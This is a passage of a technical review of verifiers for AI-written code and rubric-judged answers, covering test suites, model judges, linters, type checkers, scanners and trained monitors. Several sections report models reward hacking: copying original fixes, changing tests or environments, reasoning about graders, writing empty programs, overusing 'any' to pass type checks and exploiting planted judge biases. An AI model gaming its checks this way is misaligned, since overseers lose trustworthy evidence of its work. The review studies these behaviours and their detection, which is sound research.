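| Inputs written directly by a model | 42.4% | 8.0% | 47.3% |
| With generated inputs added | 64.7% | 47.7% | 76.6% |
| With inputs aimed at flawed solutions added | 79.2% | 55.9% | 82.4% |

Each new kind of input caught wrong programs that the earlier kinds had missed. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of correct programs that passed fell only from 92.3% to 91.7%, so extra checks don't have to reject much more correct work. The expected outputs for all the inputs come from human-written programs that agree with each other, so a correct program that passes the first tests will usually pass the others.

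The same TACO tests look far worse with the weaker model. He et al. point out that weaker programmers write more programs that work but are too slow. Another possible reason, based on the earlier arithmetic, is that a weak model rarely solves the hardest problems, so a larger share of the programs the tests accept are wrong, even if the tests are no more likely to miss a wrong program.

He and colleagues also write that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, another dataset, are wrong. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) gives the same figure, based on a manual check of one passing program for each of 50 problems. It is therefore a rough estimate, and it comes from an old model.

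The AlphaCode researchers increased the average number of tests per problem from about 12 to 204 by making small changes to existing inputs, and dropped problems that still had too few tests. The share of passing programs that gave wrong answers fell from 62% to 4%, but the share that were correct but too slow rose from 26% to 42%. The added tests seldom exposed slow programs because a slightly altered small input is still small.

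### What makes a check different

Two checks differ to the extent that they use different evidence. A second model that reads the same patch and description as the first has no new evidence. It may catch something the first model missed, but a misleading comment can mislead both, and neither can determine what the program does on an input nobody has run.

Suppose the tests and the judge in the login task both pass the patch that lets in a visitor who types a single space. A second judge might easily approve it too. Running the login code on a few thousand random strings, including short ones made of spaces, would almost certainly expose the fault. But it wouldn't reveal that the patch also copies rejected passwords into the security log, because finding that requires a check that looks at the log.

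The source of a check matters as much as its type. If one model writes both the patch and its tests, it can misread the request the same way twice, and the faulty patch will pass. A developer can reduce this risk by having the tests written before the patch exists, or by someone who has seen only the request. Likewise, a judge that compares patches with the original fix might look for a function called `get_annotation`, just as the faulty tests do. The tests and the judge would then both reject a correct patch, and their objections would seem independent although both come from the original fix. If the tests have a veto, a judge that has read only the description can't overturn the rejection, but its disagreement shows the developer that something needs a closer look.

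Evidence about requirements that the description leaves out has to come from other sources, such as maintainers' reviews, users' complaints or records of how the program behaves in use.

A developer can measure what a new check adds by taking a random sample of patches that pass the existing checks, having people find the faulty ones, and counting how many of those the new check catches. Running the new check on the correct patches in the sample shows how much good work it would reject. The sample has to include patches that nothing has flagged, or it will have the same weakness as the review in *EvilGenie*.

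None of these studies reports that number for a test suite and a judge used together on code, perhaps partly because measuring it takes so much reviewing. If 2.4% of accepted patches are faulty, as in the most favourable case above, reviewers would have to read about 2,000 accepted patches to find 50 faulty ones.

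## What linters and type checkers add

Static analysis costs far less to run than a model judge, so developers can easily add it to a composite verifier. How much it contributes depends on what the findings measure and how the verifier turns them into a score.

### From findings to a score

Pylint, a linter for Python, sorts its findings into five types. According to the manual page distributed with Arch Linux, conventions are breaches of a coding standard, refactor messages point to poorly structured code, warnings concern problems specific to Python, and errors are probable bugs. A fatal finding means that Pylint couldn't finish. Pylint's documentation gives the default formula for the overall score:

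score = 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + warnings + refactor messages + conventions) / statements

The score can't fall below 0, and a fatal finding makes it 0. A program of 20 statements that uses an undefined variable, which counts as one error, scores 7.5. So does a working program of the same length with five breaches of the coding standard. Because the formula divides by length, the same error in a program of 40 statements would leave a score of 8.75.

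*Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026), a study of AI-written Python, treats Pylint's errors and warnings as evidence about reliability, and its convention and refactor messages as evidence about maintainability. A verifier that uses only the overall score loses this distinction.

A type checker works out what kind of value each expression holds and reports operations that don't fit. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a temperature conversion function that declares the temperature as text and then subtracts 273.15 from it. The Python type checker mypy reports the subtraction, which would crash the program if the temperature were text. It also reports that the function doesn't declare its return type, which doesn't affect how the program runs. Yao and colleagues reduce mypy's reports to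 a pass or a fail, so the missing declaration alone would fail the code, just as the subtraction would.

Bandit, a simple security scanner, flags risky constructs such as weak cryptography or the function `eval`, which runs text as code. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses Bandit's findings as a penalty, so code with serious findings gets a lower reward even if it passes the tests. Yao and colleagues built a more elaborate scanner that follows data through the program and reports any path on which a user's input reaches a sensitive operation, such as a database query, without a safeguard. They designed it to miss as few vulnerabilities as possible, which probably means it raises more false alarms.

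### Code that works but gets harder to change

Programs can pass their tests while becoming harder to maintain. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this by having agents extend their own programs step by step. It has 36 problems with a total of 196 steps, and the agents never see the tests. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, and later steps add support for other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes. An agent that ties its whole design to Python at the start has to rewrite much of it later.

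One of the two measures, erosion, captures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and so rises with every branch:

weight of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = weight of the functions with complexity above 10 / weight of all functions

For example, a 100-line function with a complexity of 30 has a weight of 300, and a 9-line function with a complexity of 4 has a weight of 12. A program with one of the former and ten of the latter has an erosion of 300/420, or 71%. The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 rules for wasteful patterns.

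Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7, while the pass rate on the detailed functionality tests fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%. The pass rate on the basic tests of each new feature fell more, from 64.6% to 35.5%. The agents' programs had an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 open-source Python repositories. This comparison is rough because the agents wrote new programs, while many of the repositories are mature projects.

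Pattern rules alone would have missed most of this decline. Duplicated code grew by 96% during the runs, but the density of rule violations grew by only 0.3%. To catch the decline, a verifier needs measures that compare different parts of a program or track how its functions grow.

But better structure didn't lead to more correct code. When Orlanski and colleagues told agents which wasteful habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps on which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The problems have at most eight steps, which may be too few for any maintenance benefit to show. Developers who care about structure therefore have to check it separately from correctness, and can't expect that check to find wrong programs.

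### A linter score as the whole reward

A linter score is attractive in training because it can distinguish between programs that all fail their tests. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Execution* on two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder 7B. Unlike most language models, which write from left to right, a diffusion model starts with masked positions and fills them in over many steps, so it can write a later part of a program before an earlier one.

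They trained the models with five rewards, separately and in combination:

- *Format*: the answer contains code that can be extracted.
- *Syntax*: the code parses, meaning that it follows Python's grammar.
- *Pylint*: the Pylint score divided by 10, awarded only if the code parses.
- *Similarity*: the code resembles a reference solution, with 30% of the weight on wording and 70% on structure.
- *Tests*: the share of tests that the program passes.

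Ouyang and colleagues scored the trained models by sampling three solutions to each problem and counting the problem as solved only if all three passed every test. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time would get credit for it only 51% of the time if the attempts were independent. A higher score can therefore mean that the model has become more consistent on problems it could already solve.

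The table shows the results on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and on the harder LiveCodeBench:

| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Format | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Syntax | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Pylint | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |
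| Tests, format | 48.0 | 8.9 | 68.5 | 8.7 |
| Tests, format, syntax | 53.0 | 10.7 | 67.1 | 9.3 |
| Tests, format, syntax, similarity | 49.6 | 8.4 | 70.9 | 9.3 |
| Tests, format, syntax, Pylint | 54.1 | 10.8 | 70.3 | 3.9 |
| All five | 53.9 | 9.9 | 66.5 | 11.1 |

Training DiffuCoder with Pylint as the only reward beat training it with tests by 13 points on HumanEval and by less than a point on LiveCodeBench. Ouyang and colleagues attribute Pylint's advantage to the scarcity of test reward. DiffuCoder made ten attempts at each training problem, but its average test reward stayed close to zero throughout. Pylint still gives most of the failed programs different scores, so training can favor some of them over others.

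Another experiment supports this explanation. When the team revealed a random quarter of the reference solution during training, which makes success more likely, the model trained on tests scored 68.1 on HumanEval instead of 53.9. With these hints, tests were about as good a reward as Pylint had been without them.

Whether DiffuCoder learned anything from Pylint's findings is less clear. Training with the format reward alone gave a score of 65.2 on HumanEval, although any code at all earns that reward. Almost every attempt soon earns it, and after that it hardly changes the model. So DiffuCoder may already have been about this good before training, and training on scarce test results may have made it worse. The results tables don't include the untrained models, so they don't show whether this is what happened.

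Adding other rewards to the test reward lowered DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score from 14.9 to between 8.4 and 10.8, but the full combination raised Dream-Coder's from 3.6 to 11.1. Ouyang and colleagues found that the total reward rose mainly through the parts that were easy to earn, which fits the earlier argument about sums. They suggest that extra rewards interfere when test results are already informative, as for DiffuCoder, and help when they are not, as for Dream-Coder. But they also use DiffuCoder as their example of a model whose test reward stays near zero, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

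Comparing combinations that differ only in the Pylint reward shows more directly what a linter adds. Adding Pylint to tests, format and syntax raised DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score by 0.1 points and lowered Dream-Coder's by 5.4. When the combination also included similarity, adding Pylint raised the scores by 1.5 and 1.8 points, respectively. These inconsistent effects give little reason to expect a linter score to improve correctness.

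The study also used a single random seed, limited answers to 256 tokens and tested only two small models of an unusual type. The best reward also depended on the training problems. When these were of medium difficulty, a combination gave the best LiveCodeBench result. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing rewards on running the code wherever possible, but acknowledges that such rewards are often scarce. For DiffuCoder, skipping test runs cut the time per training step by only 9.4%, so a developer who has good tests gains little by leaving them out.

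### Program analysis together with tests

Yao and colleagues give stronger evidence that static analysis adds something to tests. They trained left-to-right models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using a weighted sum of the share of tests passed and a pass/fail result from static analysis. A program that couldn't run scored −1. Their APPS+ dataset contains programming problems, which they checked with mypy. SafeSQL contains database tasks, which they checked with their own security scanner. The table gives the results for the largest model on new tasks:

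| Reward | APPS+: passes tests | APPS+: no findings | APPS+: both | SafeSQL: passes tests | SafeSQL: no findings | SafeSQL: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests alone | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Analysis alone | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

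Training on tests alone made the database programs much less safe, and the share with no scanner findings fell from 88.2% to 5.9%. A program that pastes the user's input straight into a database query can return the right results, so training on ordinary tests doesn't discourage it. When the reward included the scanner, every program was free of findings, and the share that passed the tests was only about one percentage point lower.

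The team made the same comparison on a third dataset of broader security tasks, which gives nine combinations of dataset and model size. In eight, adding the analysis reduced the share of programs passing the tests by about 3 percentage points or less, and sometimes not at all. In the ninth, the smallest model on the broader security tasks, the share fell from 73% to 59%. In all nine, training on analysis alone gave worse test results than training on tests alone, the opposite of the DiffuCoder result. This may be because these models passed enough tests at the start to learn from them.

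The quality figures come from the same tools that supplied the reward, so they can't show whether the code improved in ways those tools don't measure. Many of the gains on APPS+ may come from adding type declarations. Yao and colleagues compared rewards from their scanner with rewards from security tests, and found that models trained with the scanner passed more of the functional tests as well. That comparison is more convincing because the scanner doesn't compute the test results.

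*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that only 70 measured any quality other than the one they targeted. It then compared ten techniques on four models, with the same amount of computation for each technique. The baseline generated several attempts and picked one using a ranking based largely on static analysis.

On measures that this ranking didn't use, the baseline almost always matched or beat careful prompting, self-revision and a reviewing agent. Training the model, or repeatedly sending it the analyser's findings to fix, clearly beat the baseline on only one measure, the number of findings. A model judge rated the code from the repeated fixes lower for all four models.

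The repeated fixes also reduced correctness on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, by up to 9.94 points, even though the procedure checked its changes against public tests. Correctness did not clearly fall on contests held after the models' training data ended, so the damage may be specific to HumanEval+. Kadam's results favour using static analysis to choose among finished attempts.

### Satisfying the tools without better code

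The simplest way to satisfy a static check is to write almost nothing. In early experiments by Yao and colleagues, a model rewarded only for clean code learned to produce empty programs or comments. After their smallest model was trained on mypy's results alone, 99.8% of its programs had no findings, but the share that passed the tests fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. Adding tests limits this problem because an empty program fails them.

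Without tests, a developer needs other evidence that the program still works. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses a trained model instead of a scanner to detect vulnerabilities. Empty code would always count as safe, so the reward also favours code whose length and structure stay close to what the code-writing model produced before training, and penalises safe code that is too short or broken. This discourages empty answers but can also preserve mistakes in the original code.

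A finding also disappears if someone tells the tool to ignore it. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that does this openly with warnings from SonarQube, a code analysis platform. The agent classifies each warning as real or false, then fixes the real ones and suppresses the false ones. It can silence all warnings on one line, or silence one rule for a whole method or class. It is instructed to prefer the narrower option because a suppression that covers a class can hide warnings about code added later.

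Suppressing false alarms is part of the agent's job, so it isn't reward hacking. But a count of remaining warnings falls by one whether the agent fixes the code or suppresses the warning. A developer can limit this problem by counting suppressions separately and asking for a reason for each. Banning suppressions would force agents to rewrite sound code after every false alarm.

Code can pass a type checker by declaring less about its types. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, declaring a value as `any` turns off most checks on how the program uses it. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 type-related changes proposed by coding agents with 269 proposed by people. The agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per change, compared with 0.24 for people. The agents also used more assertions that tell the checker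 to accept a type without proof.

The average combines agents that behaved differently. Cursor added `any` about two and a half times as often as it removed it, while GitHub Copilot removed it more often than it added it. The figures are per change, not per line, so larger changes by agents could explain part of the difference between agents and humans. Lee and colleagues expected agents to use types to get around checks, but the counts don't show why an agent chose `any`. The projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' changes and 25.3% of the human ones, although the two groups may have worked on different tasks.

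Lee and colleagues recommend stricter reviews of types. A developer could also configure a linter to reject every new `any`, which would block this route automatically. But some programs handle values whose type is unknown until runtime, so a strict ban would also reject some sound changes.

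## What happens when a model is trained against the combination

A model can learn a verifier's weaknesses when it is trained against the verifier, but not when the verifier only chooses among finished programs. Four studies published between December 2025 and August 2026 examine how models behave under such training, two using code and two using written answers.

### Checking how the agent reached its patch

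Tests check only the final state of a project, so an agent that finds the original fix online and copies it passes just as easily as one that works out the fix itself. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, adds a check of how the agent arrived at its patch.

The team began with an automated review of attempts at training tasks. It had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access wherever a task didn't need it. The model, a version of Qwen-Turbo, passed the tests in 60.0% of attempts overall. The review looked for seven suspicious kinds of behaviour:

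| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving the original fix | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up outside information about the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
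| Changing the test settings or environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Only attempts that looked for the fix outside the project passed more often than average. The team concludes that its precautions removed most of the advantage from the other behaviours. It is also possible that agents tamper with tests mainly on tasks they are already failing, which would lower the pass rate of those attempts whether or not tampering works.

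The categories are also broad. One of the paper's examples of changing tests is an agent adding a new test file to reproduce a bug, which developers often do.

During training, a monitor records each attempt's commands, network access, operations on the project's history, opened and edited files, and final patch. It compares this record with a list of patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the leak it suggests and how to respond. One pattern is a search for the original pull request, the proposed change that contained the fix. If an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, the team applies a penalty to individual tokens, which lowers the reward even when the patch passes the tests.

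After each round of training, the team samples new attempts from the model, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent searches them for new shortcuts, and the team adds the recurring ones to its list before the next round.

The table shows the averages over SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. The last row is the sum of the two rows above it:

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
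|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The training curves suggest the model learned many of its shortcuts from the reward. Without the monitor, a growing share of passes came from flagged attempts, and clean passes fell sharply late in training. A developer watching only the test results would have missed this, because the overall pass rate could keep rising.

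### Scoring a model with the instrument that trained it

A clean pass is one that the monitor didn't flag, so the monitor was used both to train the model and to score the result. If the model had learned shortcuts missing from the pattern list, the monitor would have counted them as clean. Training also favours those shortcuts, because they earn the reward for passing the tests without the penalty.

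The total pass rate comes from the tests alone, so it provides some independent evidence. If the model had only learned to hide its shortcuts, the total should have stayed near 69%. It fell to 61%, so the model probably gave up shortcuts that had been earning passes. For hidden shortcuts to explain the whole improvement, they would have to make up about a third of the monitored model's clean passes, enough to bring its honest rate back down to 40%, even if the unmonitored model had no hidden shortcuts.

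The 20-point gain may overstate how much better the model became at solving problems, because the clean rate counts every flagged pass as a failure, and the unmonitored model might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut. If it could have solved all of them, its success rate without shortcuts would have been about 69%, higher than the monitored model's. Even if the monitor's verdicts are all correct, the change in ability could therefore be anything from a gain of 20 points to a loss of about 8.

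The same figures give a pass rate among unflagged attempts of 64.6% without the monitor and 61.3% with it, so the whole increase in clean passes comes from having fewer flagged attempts. The lower pass rate doesn't show that the model got worse, because the attempts without shortcuts may have been concentrated on easier tasks.

As an independent check, people could read a random sample of clean passes and count the shortcuts that the monitor missed. Or the team could run both models in an environment where the shortcuts are impossible, so that the tests alone would be enough to judge them. The paper reports neither check in its section on the monitor or its appendix of suspicious behaviours. The team did use the second method elsewhere, when it turned off network access to evaluate models that build whole projects.

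The figures are good evidence that the monitor discouraged the behaviour it was built to detect, which is useful in itself to a developer who wants agents not to copy fixes. They are weaker evidence that the model took no other shortcuts, and they can't show whether it became a better programmer.

### Judges that operate a web page

Tests are less useful for web pages, because a page can run without errors and still look bad or respond wrongly to a click. The Qwen Team therefore compared three model judges as training rewards. The *visual* and *hybrid* judges are static, meaning they work from screenshots and source code. The *interactive* judge also uses the page.

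The interactive judge works in three stages. A planning model reads the task and a description of the page and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A browser carries them out and records what happens. A judge model then scores the source code and frames from the recording against a rubric. Planning every action in advance takes less compute and is more stable than letting an agent explore, but the plan can't be changed if the first click leads somewhere unexpected.

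Models trained against the static judges learned to write longer and longer code. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The length result is more convincing, because measuring length doesn't require a judge and the paper doesn't specify which judge gave the test scores. The team attributes the result to the reward coming from how the page behaves rather than from its source code. That is a little too strong, because the interactive judge also sees the source. Longer code may have less influence on a judge that can also see whether the buttons work.

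Before this comparison, the team had tested a static judge with a detailed rubric on 671 tasks. Its ranking of eight models correlated well with the human ranking (0.81 to 0.91, depending on the version), but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between two pages. It isn't clear how the team counted ties, which could explain part of the disagreement. Errors on single pages can cancel out when a judge compares whole models, but training rewards single pages, so a good ranking of models is weak evidence that a judge will make a good reward.

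In a different kind of training, an intermediate Qwen-Plus model wrote four versions of each page, the interactive judge selected the best one, and the team fine-tuned the model on the selected pages. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. It also gained 36 rating points on QwenWebBench, an automated benchmark, but the appendix describes the interactive judge as that benchmark's scoring system, so the same judge probably selected the training pages and scored the resulting model. Repeating parts of the benchmark evaluation could also shift a model's rating by as much as 30 points. The human evaluation is therefore much better evidence, though it doesn't show what would happen if a model had many updates in which to learn the judge's weaknesses.

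### Adding a learned score to test results

The monitor takes reward away from some patches that pass the tests. *SWE-RM* (December 2025), also about code, does something closer to the usual composite verifier and adds a second score to the test result. The score comes from a model that reads the agent's transcript and patch without running anything and estimates the probability that the patch is correct. The mixing rule is

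reward = 1 + score, if the patch passes the tests

reward = score, if the patch fails them

reward = score − 0.5, if the agent didn't finish

Since the score lies between 0 and 1, a failed patch can never receive a higher reward than a passing one. Among patches with the same test result, the score determines the ranking. This matters most when every attempt at a hard task fails, because tests alone would then provide no learning signal.

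Like the early reward of Tam and colleagues, the rule also gives credit for failed work. An unfinished attempt with a score of 0.9 receives a higher reward (0.4) than a finished but faulty one with a score of 0.3. Trust-Anchored Gating avoids the risk of rewarding failed work.

The researchers used this reward to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 54.8% of the tasks, compared with 51.8% after training on tests alone. They also evaluated the models on four other benchmarks:

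| Training reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and learned score | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Learned score alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated score alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The three-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is only 15 tasks, and the model attempted each task once, so chance could account for part of it. But the combination also came first on the other four benchmarks, which makes a real but modest gain more likely. When the model was trained on the learned score alone, it improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower level of performance. The researchers attribute this to errors in the learned score that no test corrected.

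The gain most likely comes from the learned score separating attempts that the tests treat as equal. It is not evidence that the score covers gaps in the tests. The researchers trained the scoring model on about 100,000 attempts labelled by test results, so it learned to predict whether a patch would pass. They removed tasks that no attempt had solved, because the tests for those tasks were often unfair, but the scoring model had no other source of information about correctness. The benchmarks also use tests to judge patches.

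#### Why calibration mattered

A score is well calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that about 70% of the patches with a score of 0.7 are correct. To measure calibration, the researchers sort attempts into ten bins by score and calculate

calibration error = sum over the bins of (share of attempts in the bin × |share correct − average score|)

Two early scoring models, A and B, gave similar gains when used to choose the best of several attempts, raising the solve rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points respectively. When used as training rewards, model A produced steady improvement, while training with model B became unstable and collapsed. Model B's calibration error was about three times as large, and it was also worse at telling correct attempts from incorrect ones across the whole range.

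Selection can hide such problems because it uses only the attempt with the highest score. The researchers varied the balance of correct and incorrect examples used to train the scoring model. The calibration error was 0.12 with twice as many correct as incorrect examples, and 0.54 with eight times as many incorrect as correct ones. Yet when each model chose among 32 attempts, the solve rates were almost the same, at 71.0% and 70.6%.

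The Qwen Team found a similar mismatch in its judge of whole code repositories. Run on Qwen 3.7 Plus, the judge picked the best of several attempts 67.3% of the time, compared with 54.5% on DeepSeek V4 Pro. But when the judge only had to separate good attempts from the rest, the attempts accepted by the DeepSeek version did slightly better on the original tests.

The theoretical case for calibration is less convincing than the experiments. In the simplest kind of training, a higher score reinforces an attempt more strongly, so a score that is too high can reinforce faulty work. But GRPO and similar methods subtract the average score for a group of attempts at the same task, which removes any error that all the scores share. Only errors that differ between those attempts affect training, and they can also put the attempts in the wrong order.

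The experiments don't separate the two explanations either. The poorly calibrated model in the table learned from 5,000 examples, all from one source, instead of 100,000, and it was also worse at ranking attempts. It was also the only reward in its run. With the mixing rule, the tests would have prevented it from ranking a failed patch above a passing one, which might have limited the damage. Either way, a developer should measure a judge on the full range of attempts before using it as a reward, because success at picking the best one is not enough.

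### Planting a bias to see when exploitation starts

In ordinary training it is hard to say when a model begins to exploit a judge, because nobody knows the true quality of every answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by creating the weakness themselves. Their system, CHERRL, uses written answers to instructions and health questions, not code. The reward is

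reward = rubric judge's score + 0.5 × planted feature

A second judge scores the feature 1 if it finds it in the answer and 0 otherwise. In separate runs, the bonus rewarded particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. The reward is a plain sum that includes an irrelevant check, much like the sums Li and colleagues tested. The system records the two parts separately, so the researchers can see which one is raising the total.

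The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in eight settings, one for each combination of feature and subject. They counted exploitation as starting at the first training step where both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers containing the feature passed their thresholds. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, so they tried twelve pairs and used the most common result.

| Planted feature | Subject | Odds ratio before exploitation | Start of exploitation |
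|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The model never exploited the bonus in the other two settings, which rewarded blessings in answers to instructions and the special format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that it wrote such answers too rarely for training to reinforce them.

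The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means it was less common in good answers. Within each subject, the lower the ratio, the later exploitation started, probably because training towards better answers at first made the feature rarer. This pattern rests on only six runs, but it suggests that a judge's bias towards a feature less common in good answers can stay hidden for hundreds of steps, so a short trial run may make an unsafe judge look safe.

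The researchers also tried bonus factors of 0.3 and 1.0. A larger bonus made exploitation happen earlier, but the special format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of answers with every factor. The researchers attribute the slow spread to the format's difficulty, since Qwen3-4B could produce it only 66% of the time even when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

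Four of the six runs in which the model exploited a planted bias left it scoring lower than before training. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. With the bonuses for particular words and blessings, the model still improved slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively. In the instruction-following runs, all three exploited biases lowered the model's score on IFBench, a separate benchmark, to below its level before training.

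However, the score without the bonus comes from an ordinary model judge that also supplies most of the reward, so it doesn't measure true quality. If the model exploited one of that judge's natural biases, the "clean" score would rise, just as the monitor would count an unknown shortcut as a clean pass. The design can measure the planted gap because it leaves out all the others.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for the start of exploitation in the training records without access to the separate scores. It compares early answers with late ones, suggests what shortcut the model may be using and narrows down when the model began using it. Over the six runs, the better version of the agent misjudged the start by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six cases completely. The comparison includes only runs in which exploitation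 occurred, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Hiding part of the rubric at every step

A fixed rubric gives a model a stable target. If "well organised" appears in many rubrics, a model can earn that credit repeatedly by starting every answer with the same tidy headings. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the reward for such habits by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. The reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that an answer meets. All attempts at a question are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

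This work also studies written answers, in this case to medical and scientific questions. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, it and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to questions from other benchmarks. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, so using it throughout training would have been expensive.

Without dropout, the two judges' scores for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose together on medical questions until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

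The table compares training on the full rubric and training with about half the criteria hidden. The values are averages over steps 400 to 600, and the gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's.

| Model | Criteria hidden | Medicine, stronger judge | Medicine, gap | Science, stronger judge | Science, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| 8B | About half | 30.1 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 29.5 |
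| 4B | None | 23.2 | 46.9 | 41.6 | 46.6 |
| 4B | About half | 26.2 | 44.4 | 43.7 | 43.2 |
| 1.7B | None | 16.3 | 50.0 | 34.4 | 48.1 |
| 1.7B | About half | 16.3 | 52.5 | 37.8 | 43.9 |

Dropout usually narrowed the gap, but most of it remained, and scores still declined from their peak. On scientific questions, the 8B model lost 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could afford the stronger judge might do about as well by using it to decide when to stop training.

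This modest effect is consistent with the mathematics, because hiding criteria at random doesn't change which answers the reward favours on average, apart from the effect of GRPO's normalisation. It only makes the reward noisier, especially for answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose one answer is ahead by 4 points on one criterion and another is ahead by 1 point on each of four criteria. With half the criteria hidden, both are ahead by 2 points on average, but the first lead is either 4 or 0, while the second usually stays close to 2. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks more than it slows general improvement. The advantage persisted when they extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the training data.

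Duplicate criteria weaken the method, because a model can still earn credit for a habit if one copy remains. When two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and hid each group together. They report that this raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and subject.

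Differences of that size could be due to chance. Almost every configuration had a single run, but the 4B medical model had two runs for each kind of dropout. Hiding criteria separately gave 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so the 3-point gain in the table did not appear in the second run. Hiding groups gave 25.1 and 25.9, which was worse than separate hiding in the first pair of runs and better in the second. The differences in the 8B model's science results are large enough to be more convincing.

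The stronger judge is also an imperfect measure of quality. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias couldn't make its score fall while the training judge's score rose, but a bias that depends on the style of the answers could. Both judges also score the same criteria, so the gap between their scores reveals credit that the training judge gave wrongly, but not faults outside the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such faults were a large problem even when the scoring was accurate.

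### Whether the gap shrank or moved

In several of these experiments, a fault became smaller or less common. The monitor nearly eliminated the shortcuts on its list, the interactive judge removed the reward for longer code, and hiding criteria usually reduced unearned credit. These results count against the most pessimistic view, that an extra check can only replace one fault with another of the same size.

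The successful changes gave the verifier information it had lacked. The monitor observed how the agent found its fix, and the interactive judge observed what the page did when someone used it. Methods that only rearranged the existing signals did less. Hiding criteria slowed the decline without stopping it, and the size of the bonus in CHERRL made little difference to how fast the special format spread. The score in *SWE-RM* was a prediction of the test results, and its benefit was faster, steadier learning rather than the detection of new faults.

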